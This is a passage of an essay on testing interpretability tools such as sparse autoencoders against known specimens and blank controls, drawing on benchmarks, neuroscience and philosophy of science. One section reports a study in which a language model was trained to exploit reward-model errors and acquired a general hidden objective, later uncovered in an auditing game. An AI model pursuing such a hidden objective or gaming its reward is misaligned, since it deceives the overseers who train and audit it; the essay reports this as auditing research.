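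These percentages weight all features equally, however often they are active. If a dictionary recovered features strictly in order of frequency, recovering 8% of them would cover about 55% of all activity in this experiment, and recovering 43% would cover nearly 99%. TopK's result is therefore quite good for describing what a model usually does, but much less good for finding a dangerous behaviour that the model rarely shows.

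It is less clear why three of the four types failed when all the features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on every activation leaves training less room to find another set of directions that works nearly as well. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also point out that mathematicians already knew a good sparse reconstruction need not use the original directions.

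The features in the artificial activations also interfered heavily with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, positive or negative. With 19 other features active at similar strengths, the interference with any one feature is typically about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44 of its own strength. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which could reduce the interference and make the task easier, although Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic test would only be harder because real features are correlated. TopK's near-perfect score when features were equally frequent shows that they could be recovered, so interference alone can't explain why the other three did worse in that experiment.

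### How a perfect reconstruction can miss everything

Correlated features are a simpler case in which a dictionary can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions. Suppose two features at right angles always occur together, with equal strength. As in the earlier sparsity penalty example, a single latent pointing midway between them reconstructs their activations exactly. Its cosine with each feature is only 0.71, so at a threshold of 0.8 the dictionary has recovered neither feature, even though the explained variance is 1.

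Two features that always occur together could reasonably be counted as one. Nothing in these activations could show that they are separate, and the right answer is "two" only because the researcher chose two. A later layer in a real model might use them separately, but finding that out would require an experiment on the model.

The objection is weaker if the features sometimes occur alone. Suppose that 90% of the activations containing either feature contain both, the other 10% contain just one, and every feature present has strength 1. The single latent still rebuilds the 90% exactly, but it loses half the squared length of each activation in the other 10%. The average loss is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, out of an average squared length of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, which is less than 3%. The activations now contain clear evidence of two features, but using a single latent for both adds very little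 error.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial specimen that includes such correlations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Many of the features form trees, as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" would. A feature can be active only if the one above it is, and two features directly below the same one can't be active together. The paper recommends training dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, because a real dictionary probably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

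Each latent was scored as a detector for the feature it matched best, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with false alarms and missed cases. Matryoshka dictionaries did best, reaching about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct answers averaged 0.97, so the activations contained most of what the dictionaries missed.

The dictionary with the best reconstruction was a different type, called matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Its latents matched the true features poorly, so someone who compared the dictionaries by explained variance alone would have picked the wrong one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they interfered more, matching pursuit reconstructed its input better but recovered the true features less well.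 Making the features more correlated also generally raised explained variance while slightly lowering F1, as we would expect from the two-feature example.

### Two groups with the same specimen

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of dictionary on SynthSAEBench. TopK again did best, and Matryoshka did worst. With 20 latents allowed to be active at once, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include plain TopK, had ranked Matryoshka first for recovery, ahead of BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

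The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso noticed that Matryoshka dictionaries do worse when few latents can be active, apparently because some latents stop activating. That may be part of the explanation, although Matryoshka dictionaries still came last when Korznikov and colleagues allowed 100 active latents. Knowing the features exactly made the disagreement easy to see, but it was not enough to tell whether a type of dictionary was poor or had been trained badly. Another group could settle this by swapping the two groups' training settings.

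Researchers can also use known features to check the scores used to judge dictionaries on real models. A useful score should rise with the true quality of the dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 dictionaries on the SynthSAEBench activations, then added some deliberately spoiled ones, with random or shuffled directions, and a perfect one made from the true features.

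One popular score, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the user switches off the latents most associated with the irrelevant property. Chanin found that better dictionaries tended to get lower scores when the user switched off many latents. A related score, targeted probe perturbation, fell during training on a real model, which would mean that training makes a dictionary worse. Chanin recommends using neither. The most reliable score tested how well a few latents could identify a property, using 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but even this score did not separate similar dictionaries well.

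Chanin could not use artificial activations to test automatic labelling, in which one language model describes each latent and another checks the description. A random direction has no meaning in words, so no label for it could be right or wrong. The artificial tests can therefore show that a latent has the right direction, but not that anyone would understand it correctly. This is a large gap, because most users of a dictionary rely on its labels.

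### Networks that run a known program

Artificial activations involve no computation, so testing an attribution graph requires a network whose steps are known. The tiny hand-built network that revealed the missing step in a cross-layer transcoder is one example.

Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes such networks. The user writes a short program, for example to sort a list or check that brackets match, and Tracr translates it into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use. The user therefore knows what every layer is for. But the weights are far tidier than those that training produces. Different variables normally get separate dimensions, so there is no superposition unless the researcher compresses the network. A tool might succeed on a compiled network only because Tracr has already separated the variables.

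InterpBench (2024) is a collection of small transformers that give up some of this certainty in exchange for weights that look more like those of an ordinary network. Each transformer is also based on a known program, but it learns to follow the program through training. The training procedure copies internal activations from one input to another and penalises the network unless its output changes as the program specifies. It also penalises any effect from parts of the network that are meant to play no role. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider InterpBench useful for testing methods that look for circuits, but not directly applicable to sparse autoencoders, because knowing which part does a job doesn't reveal which directions it uses.

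The tasks are still small, and the training forces the network to keep its steps in assigned places. Language models aren't trained this way. A tool that can't find a circuit researchers deliberately kept in one place will probably have trouble finding circuits in a language model. Even if it succeeds, we still don't know how well it works when a job is spread over many parts that also do other jobs.

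### Board games and planted objectives

Researchers can also test a tool on a trained network whose subject they can check. A model trained on lists of chess moves is never given the board, but anyone can replay the moves to work out where the pieces are. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues used statements such as "there is a knight on F3" to test sparse dictionaries on chess and Othello models. The dictionaries captured much of the board, but less than classifiers trained with the correct positions.

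The researchers know where the pieces are, but not how the model represents their positions. This distinction mattered in work on Othello. Researchers first used simple linear classifiers to predict whether each disc was black or white, and the classifiers did badly. Later researchers used the same kind of classifier to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and it did well. The model had represented the board in a sensible way that the first researchers had not thought of. A dictionary that found the directions for player and opponent could have failed a test based on black and white.

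The most realistic test cases are language models in which researchers have planted a behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that this training had not rewarded, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective and not just separate habits.

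Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Researchers call this an auditing game. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders along with other methods, such as questioning the model and searching the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

An auditing game tests whether people reach the right conclusion, which is what users of these tools care about. It is less informative about any one tool, because the successful teams had many other resources and their success doesn't show how much the dictionary contributed. Marks and colleagues also knew what they had trained the model to do but not which directions it used, so they could score a team's conclusion but not an individual latent.

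Collins's objection to artificial pulses in gravitational-wave detectors applies here too. A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because the researchers train the model on many documents about it. Researchers could make the game harder by planting the same objective with progressively less training and comparing how often teams find it at each level of training.

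### Donkey Kong on a known processor

Neuroscientists have also tried their methods on something they already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip in the Atari game console. Another team had already dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon under a light microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the voltage on every wire while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

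Jonas and Kording treated the three games as three behaviours of an animal and applied standard methods of analysis. In one experiment they disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped one game but not the others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game happened to need in circumstances where the others did not, so none is specialised for *Donkey Kong* or any other game. A neuroscientist who found neurons like that might wrongly conclude that they were specialised for the behaviour.

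*Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) summarises the study as finding that the methods gave results strikingly similar to those from real brains, but that none of them explained how the processor works. The usual objection is that a processor is very unlike a brain: engineers designed it, a clock keeps its parts in step, and losing a single transistor can stop it entirely, while brains survive the loss of many neurons. Methods suited to brains might therefore fail on a processor for reasons that don't apply to brains.

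This is a fair objection to concluding that the methods don't work in neuroscience, but the more awkward problem remains that the results looked normal. If a method gives normal-looking results on a system it fails to explain, then normal-looking results from a brain are weak evidence that it has explained the brain. A tidy attribution graph is weak evidence that a language model has been explained, for the same reason. A language model is in some ways between a brain and a simulated chip, since it learns as a brain does but is as open to inspection as the chip.

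### When a result carries over to a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a "lower-bound test". Its artificial activations are constructed as sums of directions, the structure that sparse dictionaries assume. They argue that a dictionary that fails on these activations is unlikely to work on a language model.

A tool's failure on an artificial model is persuasive evidence against it when the cause of the failure is also present in language models. Matching pursuit, for example, did badly because it used interference between features, which superposition would produce in any model. Earlier tests on language models had also found good reconstruction and poor latents. The evidence is weaker when the artificial model may be harder to analyse than a real one, as the model with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions could be. Similarly, a microscope that can't resolve lines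 0.11 micrometres apart may still be good enough for looking at a cell.

Success on an artificial test case is harder to generalize to real models, because a tool may depend on something that only the artificial case has. After TopK did so well on artificial activations, Korznikov and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 2B. Versions with parts held at or near random values scored almost as well as the normal version, as they did for the other types. They conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified setting. Their evidence doesn't establish this, though it may be right, because they also argue that the standard scores can't show whether a dictionary has found real features. If so, those scores could also fail to reflect a real advantage of TopK.

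One reason to trust an artificial specimen is that tools behave on it as they do on real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that appear in both. For example, Matryoshka dictionaries have good latents but poor reconstruction, and allowing more active latents catches more cases of a feature but also produces more false alarms. These matches are encouraging, but researchers knew the patterns before the benchmark existed, and some of the evidence from real models comes from scores that Chanin later found to be noisy. Stronger evidence would be if researchers used the benchmark to predict something new about dictionaries for language models and then observed it.

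Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that they don't know how many features a real model has, how strongly those features are correlated, or what else their benchmark leaves out. They estimate that features overlap in the benchmark about as much as they would in Gemma 2 2B if that model had a billion features, but the billion is a guess.

A single score on one test model isn't worth much when it's unclear how realistic the model is. Nobert's plates were more useful than a single set of lines because each had a series of increasingly fine bands, which let Woodward find the limit of his microscope. Researchers can do the same by making features gradually rarer, more crowded or more correlated until a dictionary fails. They then only have to judge whether the features they care about are likely to be beyond that point, which is easier than judging whether the whole test model resembles a language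 model.

Researchers can also make such a series inside the model they want to study. For example, they could train copies of a language model to respond to an invented word that appears in one passage in a hundred, one in ten thousand or one in a million, and then train a dictionary on each copy. If the dictionaries find the most common version but miss the rarest, then failing to find some other rare response would be weak evidence that the model lacks it. Finding all three would be more reassuring, but mainly about features as simple as a response to one word.

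## Testing the tool where there is nothing to find

Testing a tool on a known specimen shows whether it can find what is there, but not whether it also reports things that aren't. A tool that reported a feature in every direction it examined would find every planted feature and so pass every such test. To catch this fault, researchers need a blank, or what biologists call a negative control, which lacks the thing they are looking for. If a tool gives the same results on the blank as on the model, those results are not evidence about the model.

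### A dead salmon and a portrait made of noise

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. It divides the scan into small cubes called voxels, and a standard analysis tests each voxel separately. In the salmon, this analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the photographs. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so at least one false positive is almost certain. *Science News* reported in *Trawling the brain* that the active regions disappeared when Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

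Many researchers studying living brains also left out the same correction. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction.

Even a formal correction for false positives can fail. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson took scans of 499 healthy people who had been lying at rest, and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. Any difference they found between groups was therefore a false positive. They ran about three million such analyses with the usual software. The false-positive rate should have been 5%, but with some settings it reached 70%. The worst results came from methods that look for clusters of neighbouring active voxels, on the reasoning that several are rarely active side by side by chance. The software's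 estimate of that chance was wrong because it relied on false assumptions about how noise spreads through the brain.

Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, objected that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, which the 2016 study left at the default. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) replied to this and other criticisms in *Cluster failure revisited*. The objection is a reason to test a whole procedure, with its actual settings, on a blank made from real data. A formula for the error rate can be wrong if its assumptions about the noise are wrong.

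Electron microscopists can also use images of pure noise as a blank. To study one kind of molecule, they take thousands of images in which it is barely visible, shift and rotate each image to best fit a reference picture, and average them so that the noise cancels out. In 2013 the molecular biologist Richard Henderson warned his colleagues about a problem he called "Einstein from noise". Aligning 1,000 images of pure noise to a portrait of Einstein and averaging them produces a recognisable portrait of Einstein.

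Suppose, for example, that each image has 4,096 pixels of noise and the computer can try it in 1,000 unrelated positions. In a random position, the cosine between the image and the portrait is typically about 0.016. In the best of the 1,000 positions, it is about 0.05, still too low for anyone to see a face. But averaging 1,000 images, each in its best position, preserves their shared slight resemblance to the portrait and cancels most of the remaining noise, raising the cosine to about 0.85.

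The error here comes from using the expected answer to prepare the data, so correcting for multiple tests would not help. Someone who groups the nodes of an attribution graph by hand with a mechanism already in mind runs a similar risk. A suitable control would be to shuffle the labels among the latents and see whether the person still finds a sensible mechanism.

### A hundred thousand latents

Early brain-imaging studies often counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a strong result less than once in a thousand tests. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that this threshold could give up to 100 false positives with more than 100,000 voxels.

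The same arithmetic applies to a dictionary with 100,000 latents. Suppose a researcher tests which latents are more active on text about fraud than on other text, and accepts any with p below 0.001. If none of them is related to fraud, about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 will still pass by chance. If ten latents do respond to fraud and all ten pass, the list has about 110 entries, and about nine in ten are false. A reader who looks only at the most plausible entries will probably not notice that most of the list is false. With 30 million latents, there would be about 30,000 false entries.

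The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, the researcher would accept only latents with p below 0.05/100,000, or 0.0000005. This is often too strict. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that the correction misses real effects in brain scans because neighbouring voxels behave alike. Many latents also behave alike, especially when a larger dictionary has split one latent into several.

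The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and controls the share of false results on the list. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with *k*/100,000 × 0.1. If the tenth is below 0.00001, the researcher can keep the ten latents with the smallest p-values and expect at most about one of them to be false.

These corrections deal only with chance. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the salmon the easy case. It argues that the harder cases are effects that are far larger than chance would produce but also appear in a network that has learned nothing.

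### Networks with random weights

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some methods still produced plausible maps that outlined the object, much as a simple edge detector would. The maps from other methods changed a great deal, as they should. Someone judging the maps by eye could not have told which methods depended on what the network had learned.

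Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the equivalent for sparse dictionaries. They trained dictionaries on Pythia, a family of public language models, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some copies also had random embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the model's input, while others kept the original embeddings. They also included the models as they were before training.

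Each latent received an automatic label, and its score reflected how accurately a language model could judge from that label whether tokens marked in other passages had really activated the latent. In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of a one-layer model had also found that such scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. Explained variance was often similar for trained and random networks.

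As a further control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model on inputs where each token received a new list of random numbers every time it occurred, so that "Texas" never had the same numbers twice. The scores fell to about the level of guessing, which shows that the labelling procedure doesn't produce convincing labels from just anything.

The difference between the two controls helps explain the main result. Random weights destroy what the model learned but leave the structure of the text. Suppose a token's embedding is *af* + *bg*, where *f* and *g* are two directions and *a* and *b* are their strengths. Multiplying it by any fixed matrix *W* gives

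W(af + bg) = a(Wf) + b(Wg)

The result is still a sum of two directions with the same strengths, so a dictionary can find *Wf* and *Wg* as easily as *f* and *g*. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but when Heap and colleagues passed word embeddings through a small random MLP, sparse dictionaries rebuilt the output even more easily than the input. The researchers leave open whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

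A latent for the word "Texas" in a random network therefore reflects something real, because the text contains the word and the activations carry that information. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model had learned a concept of Texas. A random network can serve as a control for what training adds, but it is a poor control for anything already in the input.

Heap and colleagues also found that they could distinguish trained from random networks by how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. They measured this as entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent active on a single token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as it should if later latents stand for more abstract things, but stayed low in random networks. High entropy is not enough to show learning, because it also occurred when the inputs were noise. But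 a latent with both high entropy and an accurate description is better evidence of learning than one with only an accurate description.

### Measuring how much a model adds

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies a method to the trained model and records a score, then applies the same method to *B* randomised versions. The p-value is

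p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If a trained model beats all 100 randomised versions, its p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty versions are enough to get a p-value just below 0.05.

The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Using any layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, a probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random versions of BERT, although the later layers showed an upward trend. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

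The third case shows why it helps to report the size of the difference. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in a small Pythia model. From the embeddings alone, it accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, probably because place names in the same region often share words or spellings. After layers of random weights, this fell to about 38%. The probe did slightly better with the trained layers than with the embeddings, and by the end it did clearly better than with the random layers. So the model does add geographical information, but someone who compared the probe only with guessing would credit the model with much that was already in the names.

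This test runs into the multiple-comparisons problem if a researcher applies it to 100,000 latents separately. To reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000005, each latent would have to beat two million random networks. The researcher can use much less compute by recording only the best score that any latent achieves in each random network, and accepting a latent in the real model only if it beats nearly all of those best scores. This also accounts for latents that behave alike, since the random networks contain them too.

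*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most improvements to the field's methods so far, such as random baselines and probes with limited capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its response to people who think the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The argument seems right, though it doesn't show that every study needs a formal test. The paper exempts exploratory work, so a person can browse latents without running a blank as long as they treat what they find as a guess to test later.

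### Random tasks

A probe can also succeed because it learns the answers itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a blank test for this, which leaves the network unchanged but makes the task meaningless. They assigned each word in the vocabulary to a random category, so that "dog" might always be in category 7 and "ran" always in category 2. Nothing in a language model could represent these categories, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's category.

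A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. As a hypothetical example, if a large probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels, its success would be weak evidence about the model. A simpler probe that scored 96% and 70% would be much stronger evidence, despite being slightly less accurate.

A user who searches a dictionary for latents that match a list of properties can run the same kind of test by shuffling the properties among the passages and searching again. The best match for a shuffled property shows how good a match can arise just because the dictionary is large.

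### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left both the model and the task alone and randomised the tool. They built three kinds of partly random dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta:

- The frozen decoder has random latent directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and may change them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
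- The frozen encoder has random directions for detecting when a latent should be active. Training adjusts the thresholds and the directions that the latents write.

If the standard scores measure how well a dictionary has learned the model's features, ordinary dictionaries should beat the three frozen baselines easily, but the scores were close. The best interpretability score among the baselines was 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary. In sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent can identify a property such as sentiment, the corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72. Guessing gives 0.50 on both tests. On causal editing, the baselines scored slightly higher, 0.73 to 0.72.

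Causal editing tests whether a user can change one fact without changing others. For example, a program is trained to select which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

Those comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each test. The full results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 latents active at once, are less even:

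| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues use too strong a word when they say that their baselines "match" ordinary dictionaries, because no single baseline does so throughout. Across two models and three layers, they compared baselines with ordinary dictionaries 30 times on each measure. The ordinary dictionaries were significantly better in explained variance every time, in probing 21 times and in editing 20 times. Only three dictionaries of each kind were trained, so real differences could have gone undetected in the other comparisons. Their more careful conclusion, that a good score doesn't guarantee a meaningful dictionary, is still justified. A dictionary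 with fixed random directions came within 0.03 of an ordinary one in probing, which should not happen if probing measures whether the directions are right.

An edit that does nothing should score about half on editing, because it never changes the target and always preserves everything else. On Llama, one frozen-decoder dictionary explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The ordinary dictionaries scored only about 0.53 on Llama and about 0.51 at a later layer of Gemma. In these two settings, the baselines and the ordinary dictionaries have similar scores because neither does much. The result at layer 12 of Gemma, where both score above 0.7, is much more informative.

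### How random the soft-frozen dictionary is

The baseline with the best editing score is also the least random. Its latents must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which lets them turn by up to about 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the latents have plenty of room to learn.

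Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent is almost certainly unable to line up exactly with a given feature. This is correct, but a latent may not need to line up exactly to be useful for editing.

They also tried a tighter limit, a cosine of 0.95, which lets only about 0.31 of a latent's length lie along a new direction. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, which suggests that most of the allowed angle is unnecessary. But when they froze the same kind of random directions completely, the score dropped to 0.56, and explained variance dropped from 0.69 to 0.43. The small movement still allowed at 0.95 therefore made a large difference, and the soft-frozen dictionary is better described as a restricted dictionary than as a blank.

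The interpretability score of 0.87 has a similar problem. It comes from the soft-frozen dictionary, whose encoder was trained, and it depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents they tested in a BatchTopK dictionary scored above 0.7.

Ordinary dictionaries may also be close to random. Korznikov and colleagues found that one ordinary dictionary had an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Its final explained variance was 0.86. After 10% of training, many directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their starting points. If most directions stayed that close for the rest of training, the soft-frozen dictionary would score well because it resembles the ordinary one, and labels on individual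 latents would deserve less trust in both.

### Whether the score or the tool has failed

When a blank scores as well as the real case, the dictionary may have found nothing, or the score may not distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues favor the second explanation and describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues describe their own work in much the same way.

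Evidence from board games supports this reading. Heap and colleagues note that, in Karvonen and colleagues' tests on chess, dictionaries extracted considerably more of the games' structure from trained models than from random ones. The same kind of tool therefore passed a random-weight test when the score measured something definite. Heap and colleagues suggest another explanation. They argue that useful concepts in language tend to be rare, like the words for them, so text already has the kind of structure that dictionaries look for, while chess may not. Both explanations could be partly right.

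Sparsity alone may also raise automated interpretability scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.87 for neurons in a model built so that few are active at once, and 0.67 for neurons in an equally wide model without that restriction. The paper presents this as evidence that sparsity makes neurons more interpretable. But a unit that is active on only a few kinds of text may simply be easier to describe, whether or not the description matches anything the model uses. All the frozen dictionaries are sparse too, which could explain some of their success. Scoring a random network with equally sparse neurons would help separate these explanations.

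Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that, for image models, the standard interpretability measures for dictionaries did not correlate with one another or with an automated score they had checked in a user study. Because the measures don't correlate, at most one of them can be a good measure of interpretability, so a failure on one is weak evidence against the tool.

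These findings don't show that the tool is reliable, however. If the only evidence for a dictionary is a high score, and a blank scores nearly as well, the user still doesn't know whether the dictionary's latents are features.

### Choosing a blank for a claim

A blank should lack what the claim is about but keep everything else that could produce the same result. Randomizing all the weights removes so much that almost any trained model will look different from the blank in some way, while a blank that keeps too much may still contain what the claim is about.

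| Claim | Suitable blank |
|---|---|
| The labels reflect something in the activations | The same model, with new random inputs for each token |
| Training produced this latent | Random weights, with the trained embeddings kept |
| This layer computes the property | Random weights in this layer only |
| This latent tracks fraud | The same latents, with the fraud labels shuffled |
| The dictionary's learned directions matter | A frozen decoder |

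*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends, among other controls, rotating all the activations at random, which takes little compute. A rotation keeps all the information but mixes the neurons together, so it is a good control for the claim that individual neurons are meaningful. It doesn't work as a control for a dictionary trained afresh on the rotated activations, because training can recover the same directions in their new positions.

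A suitable blank for the Texas latents in the Dallas graph would be to change other latents on the same prompt, chosen at random from those that are equally active, and count how often the answer changes to "Sacramento". A random network would be the wrong blank because it can't answer the question, so there is no answer for an intervention to change.

The choice also depends on how much computing each test takes. Shuffling labels takes almost none, because the researcher can reuse stored activations. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so adding three baselines to a study of that size is practical. Most laboratories can't reasonably be expected to train three more dictionaries with 30 million latents, but they could compare a smaller dictionary for the same model with its baselines and check whether the scores they plan to rely on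 differ.

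## Changing what the tool shows and watching the model

A microscopist who doubts that some part of a cell is really there can try to inject fluid into it. In *Microscopes*, Hacking describes an experimenter who makes a fine glass needle under the microscope and watches it jerk through the cell wall. The experimenter then turns a screw on a plunger large enough to hold, and fluid oozes from the needle's tip inside the part that the image shows. In Hacking's telling, he bursts the cell and has to start again. He thinks people learn to see through a microscope by doing things like this, much as scuba divers learn to see underwater by swimming around.

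The experiment is persuasive because the screw and the needle don't depend on the lens. If the part were only an optical effect, the needle would have nothing to enter. But injection doesn't rule out every artefact. If a preservative had produced a clump in the cell, the microscopist could inject fluid into it and still not learn that living cells contain no such clumps.

Researchers can change a latent in a neural network and watch what the model does. A biologist can prod a cell with a needle that is separate from the microscope, but the dictionary that shows researchers the latent also determines which activations they change. A mistake in the dictionary therefore affects both what they see and what they change. Only the model's response to the change doesn't depend on the dictionary.

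### Hacking's argument from use

Hacking argued more broadly from such cases that scientists should accept an unobservable thing as real once they can use it to produce effects elsewhere. A friend told him about an experiment in which physicists raised the charge on a niobium ball by spraying it with positrons and lowered it by spraying it with electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". His main example is PEGGY II, an electron gun that physicists built to study weak neutral currents. Its designers relied on a few "home truths" about electrons, such as their mass, charge and spin, without having to agree on a full theory. Hacking expected the gun to keep working even if physicists had to radically revise their theory of electrons.

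Hacking's argument is narrower than the slogan. Miller points out in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* that it covers electrons and protons but not neutrinos or black holes. Hacking also denies that physicists build an instrument and then infer from its success that electrons exist. By the time they design an instrument like PEGGY II, they take electrons for granted and are investigating something else. Researchers who change a latent to find out whether it is real are at an earlier stage, so Hacking's argument doesn't yet apply to them. It would if they routinely used latents to find out other things about models.

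One objection is that people have manipulated things that don't exist. The chemist Georg Ernst Stahl apparently added phlogiston to substances and removed it, and Count Rumford directed "frigorific rays" with mirrors and cones. The philosopher Axel Gelfert says that holes in semiconductors, which are places where an electron is missing, "ain't real". But physicists can give holes a spin and inject them across a barrier, so holes pass Hacking's test.

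Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, replies that something real produced the effects in each case, though the experimenters described it wrongly. In the nineteenth century, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had colleagues wash their hands after examining corpses, to remove what he called cadaveric particles, and fewer women died of childbed fever. He had no theory of infection, but he was manipulating bacteria. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion, because Sidzińska accepts that manipulation shows only that some entity or entities are there, not which ones.

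Critics also object that nobody can manipulate a distant star or a gravitational lens. Defenders of Hacking answer that being able to manipulate something is enough to show that it is real, but that real things need not pass this test. Likewise, if changing a latent has no effect, the latent may still match something that the model represents but doesn't use on that prompt.

The weakened conclusion is of little use to someone with a sparse dictionary, who doubts whether the description of a latent is right, not whether the latent corresponds to anything in the model. An experiment on a latent is therefore useful only if a wrong description would have led to a different result.

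### The Dallas prompt

Researchers mostly use three kinds of intervention. Ablation sets a latent's activity to zero, or to its average. Steering adds some multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations. Patching copies a value from the model's run on another prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues used interventions to check their graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph has two branches. One runs from Dallas through Texas. In the other, latents for the word "capital" feed a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. Both branches feed a group labelled "say Austin". If the graph is right, suppressing one branch should leave the other mostly unchanged.

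The results matched this prediction. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas and "say Austin" latents became less active, but the "say a capital" latents barely changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" latents, the "say a capital" and "say Austin" latents became less active, while the Texas latents barely changed. Suppressing the "say a capital" latents made the model output something that wasn't a capital.

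For the swap that produced "Sacramento", Lindsey and colleagues first drew a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of California latents where the Texas group had been. They then suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones on the original prompt. Swapping in places other than American states sometimes worked too, but required larger changes. They suggest that these latents fit the mechanism less naturally.

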